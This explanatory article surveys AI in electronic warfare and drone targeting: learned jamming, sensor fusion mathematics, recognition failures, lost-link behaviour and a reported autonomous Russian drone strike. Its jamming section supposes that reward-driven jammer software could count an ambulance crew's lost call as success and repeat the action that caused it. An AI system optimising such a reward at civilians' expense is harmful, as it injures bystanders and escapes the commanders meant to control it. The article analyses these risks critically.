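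Reinforcement learning can also help decide where to place radars before they are switched on. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a network to position four radars against three jammers. The network placed one radar at a time, using the jammers' positions, the positions of the radars already placed and a map of detection probabilities. Its reward depended mainly on the area covered. Across 500 simulated layouts, the network covered 93.94% of the area on average, while two conventional search methods covered 93.75% and 93.79%. The network took a quarter of a second per layout, while the conventional methods took 25 and 31 minutes.

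Part of that speed came from hardware, since the network ran on a graphics processor and the search methods on an ordinary one. The comparison also leaves out the network's training, which took 200,000 practice layouts. When the researchers removed a penalty for straying too far from evenly spaced positions, coverage fell to 88.80%, because the network had learned to push all the radars in the same direction. Every placement still earned some reward, so training reinforced bad placements too. The penalty that prevented this came from people who already had a good idea of what a sensible layout looked like.

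In all three studies, the researchers programmed the simulated jammers' behaviour. None tested an opposing crew that changes tactics, radio reflections from real terrain, faulty equipment or an unfamiliar type of jammer. The results show that software can learn quickly when it gets good feedback and the opponent behaves in a regular pattern. There is much less evidence from actual flights.

### From DARPA's programmes to the 2026 flight

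Learned jamming predates the current wave of AI. In July 2010, DARPA invited proposals for a programme called Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), which dealt with radio communications, including the phones used to set off roadside bombs (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology*, 2010). A sister programme for radars, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, followed two years later (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar*, 2012).

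Both were meant to replace months of laboratory work with countermeasures that software devises in the field. RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016) reported that in flight tests BLADE had countered new signals in "minutes, not months". DARPA has since completed the programme, according to its *BLADE* page.

On 16 July 2026, the American defence company L3Harris announced that it had flown its electronic warfare software together with Hivemind, a piloting program from Shield AI (L3Harris, 2026). Several uncrewed aircraft carried receivers over a live test range, sensed and characterised "unknown threats" and shared the data. Hivemind, on board an L3Harris aircraft called Green Wolf, then sent the uncrewed aircraft that followed on a new route through a safe zone. According to the company, nobody intervened.

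The announcement describes only one response, a change of route. Green Wolf carries equipment for electronic attack, but L3Harris doesn't report any jamming or any learning during the flight. On the published evidence, the trial demonstrated a useful planner that reacts to new sensor data, but not a jammer that teaches itself.

People prepared the test scenario, installed the software and gave the aircraft a mission. The announcement doesn't say which limits they set, whether they had approved the possible routes in advance, how the software decided that a zone was safe or whether a safety operator could have taken over. It also doesn't give the number of aircraft or flights, the rate of missed threats or false alarms, or what made the threats "unknown". A signal missing from the emitter library but familiar from training would be a much easier test than a new type of radar.

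In an earlier announcement in March, L3Harris (2026) described a simulation that connected real hardware to simulated surroundings, in which the same two programs had found safe zones and steered around threats. In another in April, L3Harris (2026) reported that its payload had located and jammed radio threats during a US Army experiment. The company called the capability autonomous but didn't explain whether a person had approved the jamming, or how anyone had established that it "neutralized" the threats. The method matters because, as with responses X and Y, a jammer's own receiver is a poor guide to whether the jamming worked.

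### The argument for removing the operator

The main argument for leaving people out of the decision is speed. Liu and colleagues note that a modern jammer can measure a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal, and in that time the radar in Liu and colleagues' simulation would send 250 pulses. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* quotes Haigh's warning that new emitters can be lethal in "sub-minute time frames".

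Nobody can choose a jamming signal pulse by pulse, so software has to do that. The decision to start jamming a particular radar is slower, and a crew will sometimes have ten or thirty seconds to make it. The argument that speed requires automation is strongest when the threat is a missile already in flight, and weakest when an aircraft is preparing to jam a search radar it has been watching for an hour.

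A second argument is that the software's bad decisions do little harm because it can correct them almost immediately. Paul Tilghman, then a DARPA programme manager, made this argument in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* and pointed out that nobody was asking the software to control a lethal system. The argument is plausible when the only consequence is that an enemy radar goes unjammed for another second, but less convincing when the jamming affects someone other than the enemy.

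### Who else the jamming reaches

Jamming can disrupt radios other than its target. In Iraq, American jammers meant to block the triggers of roadside bombs also disrupted American troops' radios. This is harder to avoid in coalitions, because a jammer can avoid disrupting only the allied transmitters it has data on. According to JED, Haigh believes that the United States has largely failed to adopt a NATO standard for sharing spectrum observations in real time, and that permission to share is a bigger obstacle than technology.

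Civil aviation is vulnerable to jamming because satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach aircraft. In 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after interference forced two of its aircraft to turn back. During the suspension, the airport arranged an approach that didn't depend on satellite navigation. Without such an alternative, crews have to divert or work harder to determine their position. Emergency services face a more immediate problem, because an ambulance crew that cannot reach its dispatcher may arrive late or go to the wrong address.

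A jammer may be unable to detect this harm because it can't distinguish the ambulance's silence from any other, so the problem may not be corrected quickly. If the reward counts lost communications as success, the software could even score the ambulance crew's lost call as a gain and repeat the action that caused it.

The software's score is also likely to omit the risk of escalation. A state that loses its early-warning radar during a crisis may conclude that an attack has begun. Learning increases this risk because it involves experiments. The Association of Old Crows course includes "deliberate sensing (probing)", in which a system acts partly to see what happens. The crew of the affected radar may regard a brief transmission meant to gather data as a hostile act. A commander can weigh that risk before a mission, using knowledge of the political situation that a radio receiver cannot supply.

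### Giving authority in advance

People can keep control of such choices without approving every transmission. Before a mission, a commander can set where and when jamming is allowed, which types of emitter can be jammed and which responses can be used. The software then acts at its own speed within those limits. If it meets a signal it cannot identify, the default can be to listen, move away or ask an operator. Tilghman accepted a version of this when he told AFCEA that electronic warfare systems could be autonomous "within the right constrained profile".

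Armed forces already keep lists of restricted frequencies. US doctrine recognises taboo frequencies, such as international distress channels, which its forces must never deliberately jam. It also recognises protected frequencies, which friendly units need for a particular operation, and guarded frequencies, on which the enemy is transmitting and intelligence staff are listening. Jamming a guarded frequency may silence an enemy commander but also ends the eavesdropping, so someone has to weigh the disruption against the lost intelligence. Software can help manage the lists. Armada International notes that a US Army planning tool includes functions that prevent frequency conflicts.

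Engineers can enforce a limit on learning software by penalizing violations during training or by blocking them with a separate filter, and the better choice depends on how much damage a violation would do. In *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated radar to divide a fixed time budget between scanning for new objects and tracking known ones. The study did not involve a jammer. Their method penalizes the software for exceeding the budget and adjusts the penalty during training. This suits a time budget, where a small overrun does little damage. But a penalty only discourages violations, and the software may still break the limit if the reward is large enough. For a distress channel, it is safer to put a filter between the software and the transmitter that blocks forbidden transmissions regardless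 of what the software has learned.

Such a filter works even when the software has misidentified the target, because it checks what the jammer is about to transmit. But strong transmissions can still spill into neighbouring frequencies, and commanders can't put household Wi-Fi bands off limits without giving up the ability to jam the many drones that use them. Limits on power, area and duration reduce the remaining harm.

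Advance approval gives commanders the least control over software that learns to create its own jamming signals. People can examine and test every response on a list beforehand, but for signals the software has yet to create, they can approve only the limits it must stay within. The commander still has real authority, but only in broad terms, and its quality depends on how well those limits suit situations that nobody has yet seen.

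### Testing software that keeps changing

Conventional testing checks a finished product, but a learning jammer keeps changing in use. Two aircraft may leave the factory with identical software, meet different radars on their first missions and return with different success estimates, so that neither matches the version that passed the tests. GovEvents' *Assuring Cognitive EW Systems*, a notice for a talk by Haigh, warns that such a system "may never be the same twice" and calls for continuous testing instead of a single final test.

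Haigh argues that testers must validate the learning process rather than the learned model. This means running the software through many sequences of events to see how many observations it takes to change a preference, whether one lucky success can displace a proven response and how quickly the software recovers from a mistake. Some sequences should contain false feedback, such as an opponent pretending that a useless response has worked. Haigh's own list of things to evaluate includes the speed of learning, robustness to variations in the data and the system's ability to judge its own confidence.

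If 3,000 independent simulated missions produce no transmission on a protected frequency, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in a thousand missions. That estimate applies to real missions only if the simulated ones resemble them, and an opponent will look for situations the testers left out. A fixed filter is easier to verify because it doesn't learn. Testers can check its rules directly and need to repeat the check only when someone changes the filter, the frequency list or the transmitter.

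Testing also has to continue between flights. If the aircraft records each change in its estimates and the observations that led to it, specialists can decide whether to keep the change, discard it or load it onto other aircraft. They can also restore an earlier version if a change causes problems. This review can't prevent a bad decision during the mission in which the software made a faulty change, but it can keep that change from spreading to other aircraft.

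## How readings from several sensors are combined

A radio receiver can't find a drone that doesn't transmit, and a drone linked to its operator by optical fibre emits almost no radio signal. The US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a guide to drone detection, notes that fibre links are becoming more common. Finding these drones takes a radar, a camera or a microphone. Each of these also has blind spots, so armed forces use sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one set of tracks.

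### What each sensor measures and misses

*Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), a set of notes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of acoustic detection, describe many of the main strengths and weaknesses.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance, direction, and speed towards or away from the radar | Small drones that reflect little energy, low flyers among echoes from the ground, drones that hover |
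| Radio receiver | Direction and type of a transmission | Drones that transmit little or nothing; reflections can shift the apparent position |
| Camera | Shape, colour and direction | Objects in darkness or fog; distant birds can look like drones |
| Infrared camera | Differences in heat, and direction | Objects about as warm as their background |
| Microphones | Sound of motors and propellers, and its direction | Distant drones, and nearby ones in wind or loud noise |

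Sensors have different weaknesses, so one can often make up for another. A radar may measure the distance to a small object without distinguishing a drone from a bird, while a camera may show the object's wings but give a poor idea of its distance. Many systems therefore use the radar to point the camera. The FAA warned that this can go wrong if the radar misidentifies a distant airliner as a new target and turns the camera towards it.

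Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, estimated how much a second sensor can help tell drones from birds. Using footage in which both were only 12 to 16 pixels across, they calculated an upper limit on how often an ideal classifier would confuse them. The limit was 14.8% with visible light, 19.8% with infrared and 4.6% with both, which suggests that the two cameras supply partly different information. These figures depend on a simplified statistical model and assume that the software already knows where in the image to look, so they aren't the error rates of a working detector.

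### Aligning times and positions

Sensors report at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose software detects objects about 30 times a second but updates its three-dimensional map about twice a second. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second covers 10 metres in half a second, so combining a new reading with one that is half a second old can misplace the vehicle by 10 metres.

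When a new reading arrives, the software predicts where each tracked object should be at that moment, which requires some knowledge of how the object moves. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) gives the example of something that was in Shanghai an hour ago. If it is an aeroplane, it is now somewhere in east Asia, and if it has been heading west, it is somewhere around Wuhan.

The software also has to place every reading on the same map. If a radar's recorded direction is wrong by one degree, all its readings are off by that angle, and an object three kilometres away appears 52 metres from its real position. Small targets leave little room for such errors. In a sample of paired visible and infrared images, Raghavan and colleagues estimated that 16.3% of the pairs they could measure were misaligned by more than the width of a typical target. Simply overlaying those images would not line up a drone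 with its heat signature.

### Matching readings to tracks

Next, the software decides which readings belong to which objects, a step air traffic control has long relied on. *Plots, Tracks and Labels*, an article on controllers' displays, explains that the system compares individual radar detections, or plots, from successive scans and attributes them to one aircraft if they meet set criteria.

Suppose a drone's track puts it 1,000 metres away with a variance of 100, and another sensor reports an object at 1,030 metres with a variance of 400. Variance is the average squared error, so its square root gives the typical error, here 10 and 20 metres. If both distances are for the same drone and their errors are unrelated, the difference between the distances has a variance of 500 and is typically about 22 metres. The actual difference of 30 metres is not much larger than that, so the software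 accepts the match. A reading at 1,100 metres would differ by more than four times the typical amount, and the software would probably start a new track or dismiss the reading as a false alarm. Engineers call the largest acceptable difference a gate.

When several drones fly close together, a reading may pass the gate for more than one track. Say the software expects two drones at 1,000 and 1,040 metres, and readings arrive at 1,025 and 1,070. The drone at 1,040 and the reading at 1,025 are the closest pair, 15 metres apart, but matching them leaves the other drone with a reading 70 metres away. Matching the drones and readings in order gives differences of 25 and 30 metres, which is more plausible overall. To avoid matching the closest pair at the expense of the other, trackers can score complete sets of matches instead of one pair at a time.

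When two sets of matches score almost equally well, a tracker can keep both possibilities open until more readings arrive, though this takes more computing. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a filter based on a single bell curve is efficient but can't represent several well-separated possibilities. Such a filter may place a drone in the empty space halfway between two candidate positions.

### Updating the position

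Once the software has matched the reading at 1,030 metres to the track at 1,000, it has to decide how far to move the estimate. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960. It gives the new reading this weight:

K = track variance ÷ (track variance + reading variance) = 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2

The estimate moves by that share of the difference, and the variance falls by the same share:

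New estimate = 1,000 + 0.2 × (1,030 − 1,000) = 1,006 metres

New variance = (1 − 0.2) × 100 = 80

Although the second sensor's typical error is twice the track's, the combined estimate has a smaller typical error than either figure alone. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) proves that this estimate has the lowest variance of any weighted average of the two, provided that their errors are uncorrelated. Between readings the drone may turn or change speed, so the software increases the estimate's variance until the next update.

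The usual filter also assumes that no sensor has a systematic error. As Pei and colleagues note, taking many measurements reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a badly calibrated radar places every object 50 metres too far away, the error is still 50 metres after a thousand readings, even though the calculated variance keeps shrinking. The display could then show the drone's distance as accurate to within two metres when it is off by 50.

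### Estimating identity

As in signal detection, false alarms matter more when the real thing is rare. Statisticians call the share of each type of object its base rate. Suppose one vehicle in 100 on a road is military, and a sensor flags 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones. Of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are military and 9,900 are civilian. The sensor flags 95 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones, so only about a third of the flagged vehicles are military. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

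(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 32%

The probability that a flagged vehicle is military depends on the share of vehicles on the road that are military, as well as on the sensor's accuracy. If a sensor flags 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones, a flagged vehicle is 98% likely to be military when half the vehicles on the road are, but less than 5% likely when one in 1,000 is. An operator who knows only that the sensor catches 95% of military vehicles could easily mistake that figure for the probability that a flagged vehicle is military. Software that assumes the share of military vehicles typical of a front-line supply route will greatly overestimate the threat on a road full of refugees.

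A second sensor with the same rates can help a great deal, but only if its errors are largely independent of the first sensor's. The table shows how many of the 10,000 vehicles both sensors would flag.

| Second sensor | Military vehicles flagged twice | Civilian vehicles flagged twice | Probability that a vehicle flagged twice is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors | 90 | 4 | 96% |
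| Repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Repeats all of the first sensor's errors | 95 | 198 | 32% |

A second sensor adds nothing if it always makes the same errors as the first. Real pairs of sensors usually fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. Two cameras may both misidentify a lorry with an odd load as a missile launcher, while a camera and a radio receiver are less likely to make the same mistake.

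Engineers often assume that sensor readings are independent. Gammelli and colleagues acknowledge that this is not exact, since neighbouring beams from a laser scanner may hit the same object, but say that it greatly simplifies the calculation and works well in many settings. That is a good reason to use it for a robot navigating a corridor, but a much weaker one for an identification that may lead someone to fire. Courtat and colleagues suggest running conventional and AI processing in parallel and merging the results for robustness. This can catch errors that only one method makes, but if both use the same receiver, a reflection or a false signal will affect both.

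### Double counting, swapped tracks and deception

Software double-counts when it treats one piece of evidence as two. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a simple example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the combined variance is 0.5. If the estimates are copies of each other, the combined variance should still be 1.

The error grows with each copy. Suppose a faulty network delivers the reading of 1,030 metres ten times and the software treats every copy as new. The estimate moves to 1,021 metres, and the software's calculated typical error falls to about 5 metres. The real typical error is about 15 metres, worse than the track's 10 metres before the reading arrived.

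Copies of a reading can arise even when all the equipment works properly. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reports that export-restricted thermal cameras often produce fewer than nine frames a second, and that recorders repeat frames to fill a standard video of, say, 25 a second. Most frames in such a video are copies. Military networks can create copies that are harder to spot. One unit may send a track to another, which merges it with its own and sends the result back. The first unit may then mistake its own evidence for independent confirmation.

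If every reading carries its origin and time, software can discard the copies. If that history is missing, a cautious method called covariance intersection combines two variances, A and B, as follows:

1 ÷ new variance = w ÷ A + (1 − w) ÷ B

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. When A and B are both 1, the new variance is 1 whatever the weight, so the software reports no improvement. This caution also loses the real improvement available when the two estimates happen to be independent.

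A tracker can also mix up two objects. Suppose a military lorry, which the software rates 96% likely to be military, passes close to a civilian lorry that neither sensor flagged. If the tracker swaps them, both positions stay accurate, but the civilian lorry gets the 96% label. If the readings leave an even chance of a swap, the right figure for each lorry is about 48% until a new reading distinguishes them. Software that keeps only one possible match will still show 96% for one of them.

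Deliberate deception makes these error rates unreliable, because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to ordinary civilian vehicles, not to objects built to look military. If an opponent adds 100 decoys that trigger both sensors, the objects flagged twice are 90 military vehicles, 4 civilian ones and the 100 decoys. The military share falls from 96% to 46%, but software that does not account for the decoys still reports 96%. Deceiving several different sensors at once is harder than deceiving one. A jammer's false echo may look like an aircraft on radar, but a camera pointed at the same place will record empty sky. Fusion software should show the crew that disagreement instead of averaging the two readings.

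### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Error rates also change with the surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested software that identifies vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which a moving radar builds from many echoes, by day or night and through cloud. On MSTAR, a long-established public dataset with ten types of military vehicle, a modern neural network scored 99.1%. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained the network again. It still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each vehicle was similar in the training and test images, so the network could get most answers right without the vehicle.

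A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on the two simplest scenes, then tested them on new images from those scenes and on images from the other three. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

| What the network received | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
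| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In the new scenes, the network did better without the background, which had become misleading. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8% on whole images.

Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward angle moved further from the angles in the training data. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Simulated images could supply the missing angles, but *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated images don't generalise well to real measurements.

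Adding examples of only some vehicle types to the library made the network worse at identifying the others. When the network had no examples of any vehicle at the test angle, 45 degrees from its training angle, it identified 22.4% correctly. Shaya then added examples at the test angle for 30 of the 40 types. Accuracy on the ten missing types fell to 9.0%, and the network labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types it had studied at that angle. Since it identified those 30 types correctly 69% of the time, a crew might well conclude that it worked at that angle. As with unknown radars, the software gave a wrong name instead of "unknown". Because the system always knows the radar's angle, Shaya proposes that it refer an image to an analyst whenever the library has no example from a similar angle.

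The study used single images from one sensor, and a fielded system could have a much larger library. Its results are still strong evidence that a benchmark score of 99% does little to predict how well a system will perform on a new battlefield.

Lenhard and colleagues found similar weaknesses in thermal drone detection. In their main comparison, the network that missed the fewest drones still missed 42%, and 37% of its alarms were false. Only 3% of a larger network's alarms were false, but it missed 54% of drones. It missed 12% over water and 68% over urban areas. The miss rate was 65% where drones were close in temperature to their surroundings, compared with 38% elsewhere. In aerial footage from a different camera that shows heat in artificial colours, the network missed 99.9%. These figures count drones in individual frames. The share of drones that go unnoticed for a whole flight should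 be lower because a tracker can bridge short gaps, but it can't start a track on a drone that the detector never finds.

Confidence scores may not reveal such failures. Courtat and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's confidence during operations, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that when sea clutter (radar echoes from waves) changed, a detector could still give wrong answers with high confidence, so its average confidence no longer reflected its accuracy. Comparing the new data with the training data gave better estimates of the error rate.

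There is less evidence on whether fusion solves these problems, partly because few public datasets record the same drone with several sensors at once. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a research system that combines radio, sound and images. Its radio detector missed 13 of 1,776 samples containing drones and raised 14 false alarms in 384 samples without them. Its acoustic detector scored 98.1%, but a simple method using four statistics scored 93.3% on the same recordings, because the drone and background sounds came from unrelated collections and were easy to tell apart. The project could not report an accuracy for the combined system because each detector was trained on a separate dataset. Multiplying the separate error rates would assume that the detectors fail independently, which a test would need to check. *A2A-UAV* (2026) provides time-aligned readings from ordinary, panoramic and thermal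 cameras, a radio receiver and a radar on one drone, so researchers can now measure how often these sensors fail together.

### What the operator can still check

Sensor fusion is used partly so that operators don't have to work from raw readings. Under the US military's goal of a *Single Integrated Air Picture*, each object would have exactly one track number. A cleaner display makes it easier to follow many objects, but it hides some of the evidence that could reveal a mistake.

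| Error | Raw readings | Fused track | Bare label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors disagree | Visible | Visible if the display shows each sensor's reading | Hidden |
| One reading counted twice | Visible if readings carry their origin and time | Usually hidden, because the track only looks more certain | Hidden |
| Swapped tracks | Sometimes visible in images from before and after the crossing | Visible if the display keeps the history and marks the doubtful match | Hidden |
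| Old position | Visible from the time of the last reading | Visible if the margin of error grows on the display | Hidden |
| Decoy that fools every sensor | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Raw readings contain the most information in principle, but there are far too many for an operator to follow, so they are most useful when the operator can call them up for one doubtful track. A fused track is a reasonable default if it shows the margin of error, the time of the last reading, the sensors that contributed and the second most likely identity. Without these details, a red symbol looks the same whether the software rates a vehicle 32% or 96% likely to be military.

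Civil air traffic displays are meant to show controllers when an aircraft's identity is in doubt. Two aircraft sometimes transmit the same identity code by accident. According to *Duplicated SSR Code*, an article for air traffic controllers, international rules call for distinct symbols in such cases, so that the controller notices and can ask a crew to report its position. An air-defence crew may get no answer from an unidentified aircraft, so it depends even more on seeing that the identity is in doubt before anyone fires.

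## What a weapon does when its radio link is jammed

A drone operator can question a doubtful identification only while video and commands get through. The link often fails close to the target, partly because of distance. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer, it receives the jammer's signal at 100 times the power of the operator's. Near the target, the drone may also be flying low, where hills and buildings can block the link even without jamming.

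In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex described attacking an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Mex believed the drone would have missed without AI helping to guide it. Accounts like this show why armies want software on board, but not how much it should decide.

### Abort, return, continue or choose

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses its radio link. It can abort the attack and land, crash or destroy itself. It can also fly home, continue to a target a person has already chosen, or choose a target itself.

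| Response to a lost link | What the person knew | What the person decided, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | The planned route and where the link might fail | Before launch: no link, no attack |
| Return | The planned route and a way back | Before launch: no link, no attack |
| Continue to a chosen target | How the object looked in the last picture, or what intelligence said was at a location | Which object or place to attack, seconds to hours before impact |
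| Choose a target | The search area and what was likely to be in it | Before launch: the area, the types of target and the time allowed |

If a weapon aborts its attack or returns when its link is jammed, the decision to attack stays with people, although a drone that comes down with its explosives on board can still hurt someone. Returning also requires navigation that works under jamming, and it may lead an opponent to the launch site. The main military objection to both responses is that an opponent with a good enough jammer can stop every attack.

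Under the American directive, a drone that continues to a target a person chose is semi-autonomous, and one that chooses its own is autonomous. That distinction does not take into account how old the person's information is when the drone strikes. A drone flying at 20 metres a second hits its target 20 seconds after locking on from 400 metres, or 100 seconds after locking on from 2,000. A drone that flies 200 kilometres to preset coordinates at 30 metres a second takes nearly two hours, and people may have moved into the building there in the meantime. A weapon that chooses its own target has a current picture of the scene, but it can use only what its software recognises.

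A weapon can also move from one row of the table to another in flight. If a drone loses the vehicle its operator marked and then searches for a similar one, it has started choosing targets. Buyers and lawyers therefore need to know what a weapon does after it loses its target as well as after it loses its link.

### Following a marked object

*Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that terminal guidance in Ukraine covers the last several hundred metres of an attack.

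The operator marks an object in the video, and the software stores a description of its appearance. In each new frame, the software predicts where the object should be, looks for the best match nearby and steers the weapon towards it. Sensor fusion uses the same cycle of predicting, matching and updating, but here the software often has only one camera.

A basic tracker can follow an object without identifying it. It will follow a tank, a bus or a patch of shadow equally well, so if the operator marks the wrong object, the drone will probably hit it. Some systems add a network that recognises types of vehicle, which could catch a few of these mistakes but also introduces the recognition errors described in the previous section.

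If the target drives behind a building, the software can briefly predict its position from its last known speed and direction. The longer the target stays hidden, the larger the area in which it could reappear, and the more likely the software is to find something else there instead. A column of similar lorries is particularly difficult, because after smoke hides the target for a few seconds, the best match may be the next lorry in the column.

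Tracking errors can also build up gradually. An object looks different as the drone gets closer, so the software has to keep updating its stored description. If a branch covers part of the vehicle, the update may include some of the branch, and after many such updates the software may be following the tree. Updating less often reduces this drift but makes the software more likely to lose a vehicle that turns.

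The longer the approach, the more likely the software is to lose the target or switch to another object. Suppose the chance of this is 1% in each second, independent of the other seconds. The chance of still following the right object is then 0.99²⁰, or 82%, after 20 seconds, and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, after 100. These numbers are only illustrative, because real errors cluster around smoke, trees and traffic. Still, locking on from farther away gives a jammer less time to interfere but makes a tracking error more likely.

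Even a perfect tracker can't tell whether an attack is still lawful. Soldiers may surrender, a crew may abandon its vehicle, or a family may stop beside it. International humanitarian law protects people who have surrendered and requires an attacker to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. An operator watching live video might notice this and steer the drone away. Once the link is gone, the drone can respond only to changes its designers trained it to detect, and a tracker that matches shapes and textures can't recognize a surrender, an abandoned vehicle or the arrival of civilians.

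### What Ukrainian and Russian drones do on their own

Drones in Ukraine now commonly use terminal guidance, steering themselves to the target after a person has chosen it. Trench Art (2026) dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones that strike farther behind the front. One Ukrainian supplier, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules to frontline units.

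Drones also use cameras to navigate where jamming makes satellite signals unreliable. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) summarises an official Ukrainian description of software that works out a drone's position by comparing the roads, rivers and terrain below with stored satellite images. Near the target, the software switches from manual guidance to autonomous control and looks for military equipment in the live video.

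Neither function requires the software to decide what to attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that AI was improving particular functions, such as recognition and navigation, but not running whole missions. Both predate the events of summer 2026 but probably still describe most drones on the front.

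Recognising people is a more sensitive function. The Lowdown Blog (2026) reports that the drone maker SkyFall is quietly testing it in Ukraine. This does not show that software has picked out a person in an attack.

### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

In the most widely quoted comparison, from CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of drones an army needs for each hit from about seven to between one and two. Even half that gain would give commanders a strong reason to buy the software.

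The hit rate without AI is uncertain, though. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a 2024 Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, cites a Ukrainian official who put the rate at 30–50% for most units and as low as 10% for new pilots. The official expected AI to raise it to around 80%. That would be a 1.6-fold improvement for an experienced crew at 50% and an eightfold improvement for a beginner at 10%.

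These figures come largely from officials, units and manufacturers with reasons to promote the technology. The Bumblebee, an American-made quadcopter that Ukraine uses, has a reported direct-hit rate above 70%, but there is no comparison group or description of how hits were counted. None of the published rates comes from a trial that randomly assigned guided and unguided drones to similar targets.

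A drone's hit rate can vary greatly depending on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 40 to jamming, interceptors or faults before the final approach. Of the 60 that lock onto a target, 45 hit it. The manufacturer can truthfully report a hit rate of 75%, while the unit's commander, who counts every launch, sees 45%. Pilots may also save guided drones for clear, valuable targets, which would make the software look better than it is. If they save them for the worst jamming, the software would look worse than it is.

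Flights on which the software acts alone are the hardest to check. A one-way drone can't bring a recording home, so any footage from its camera has to be sent over a link. If the link fails and never recovers, somebody has to confirm the result with another drone, a satellite or a source on the ground. Published videos therefore overrepresent attacks in which the operator still had a video feed.

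A "hit" also usually means that a drone struck something, whether or not it was the intended target. If a tracker switches from a military lorry to the civilian one behind it, the strike may still count as a hit. To measure the danger to civilians, investigators would need the share of strikes that hit unintended objects, which none of these sources provides.

### Evidence that software has chosen targets

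The best-documented case is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, was flying towards a petrol station when it crashed into a wall and exploded. Kramer (2026), who reported the case for the New York Times, writes that the attack killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two others.

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports evidence from Ukrainian air defence commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Operators sent the drone towards the petrol station, and its onboard software then chose the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks. Wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city contained Nvidia computers but no radio antennas. The computers weren't encrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the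 code that specified which objects to attack.

The missing antennas alone would be weak evidence, since drones have flown to preset coordinates without a radio link for decades. The code is much stronger evidence because it shows which objects the software could select, but investigators still had to infer which one this drone was heading for when it crashed. All the evidence comes from one side in the war.

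Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. "Fully autonomous" overstates the evidence, because people chose the petrol station. If they chose that station as the target and the software only picked the point of impact, the drone was close to ordinary terminal guidance. If the software would have attacked any propane tank it found on arrival, it was selecting targets as the American directive defines it. The list of object types in the code favours the second reading.

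The deaths occurred because the drone failed to navigate around an apartment building on its way to the target. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, but would not have made the choice of target any better. According to the city's acting mayor, Russian drones hit petrol stations there 54 times in 24 days that July, killing four people.

This attack followed months of testing. DroneXL says Russia had tried self-targeting on the V2U drone before it began test-flying AI-guided Molniyas in May. On some V2U flights, a person picked the objective and the software controlled only the last part of the flight. Finding the same model of computer in two drones therefore doesn't show that both chose their own targets.

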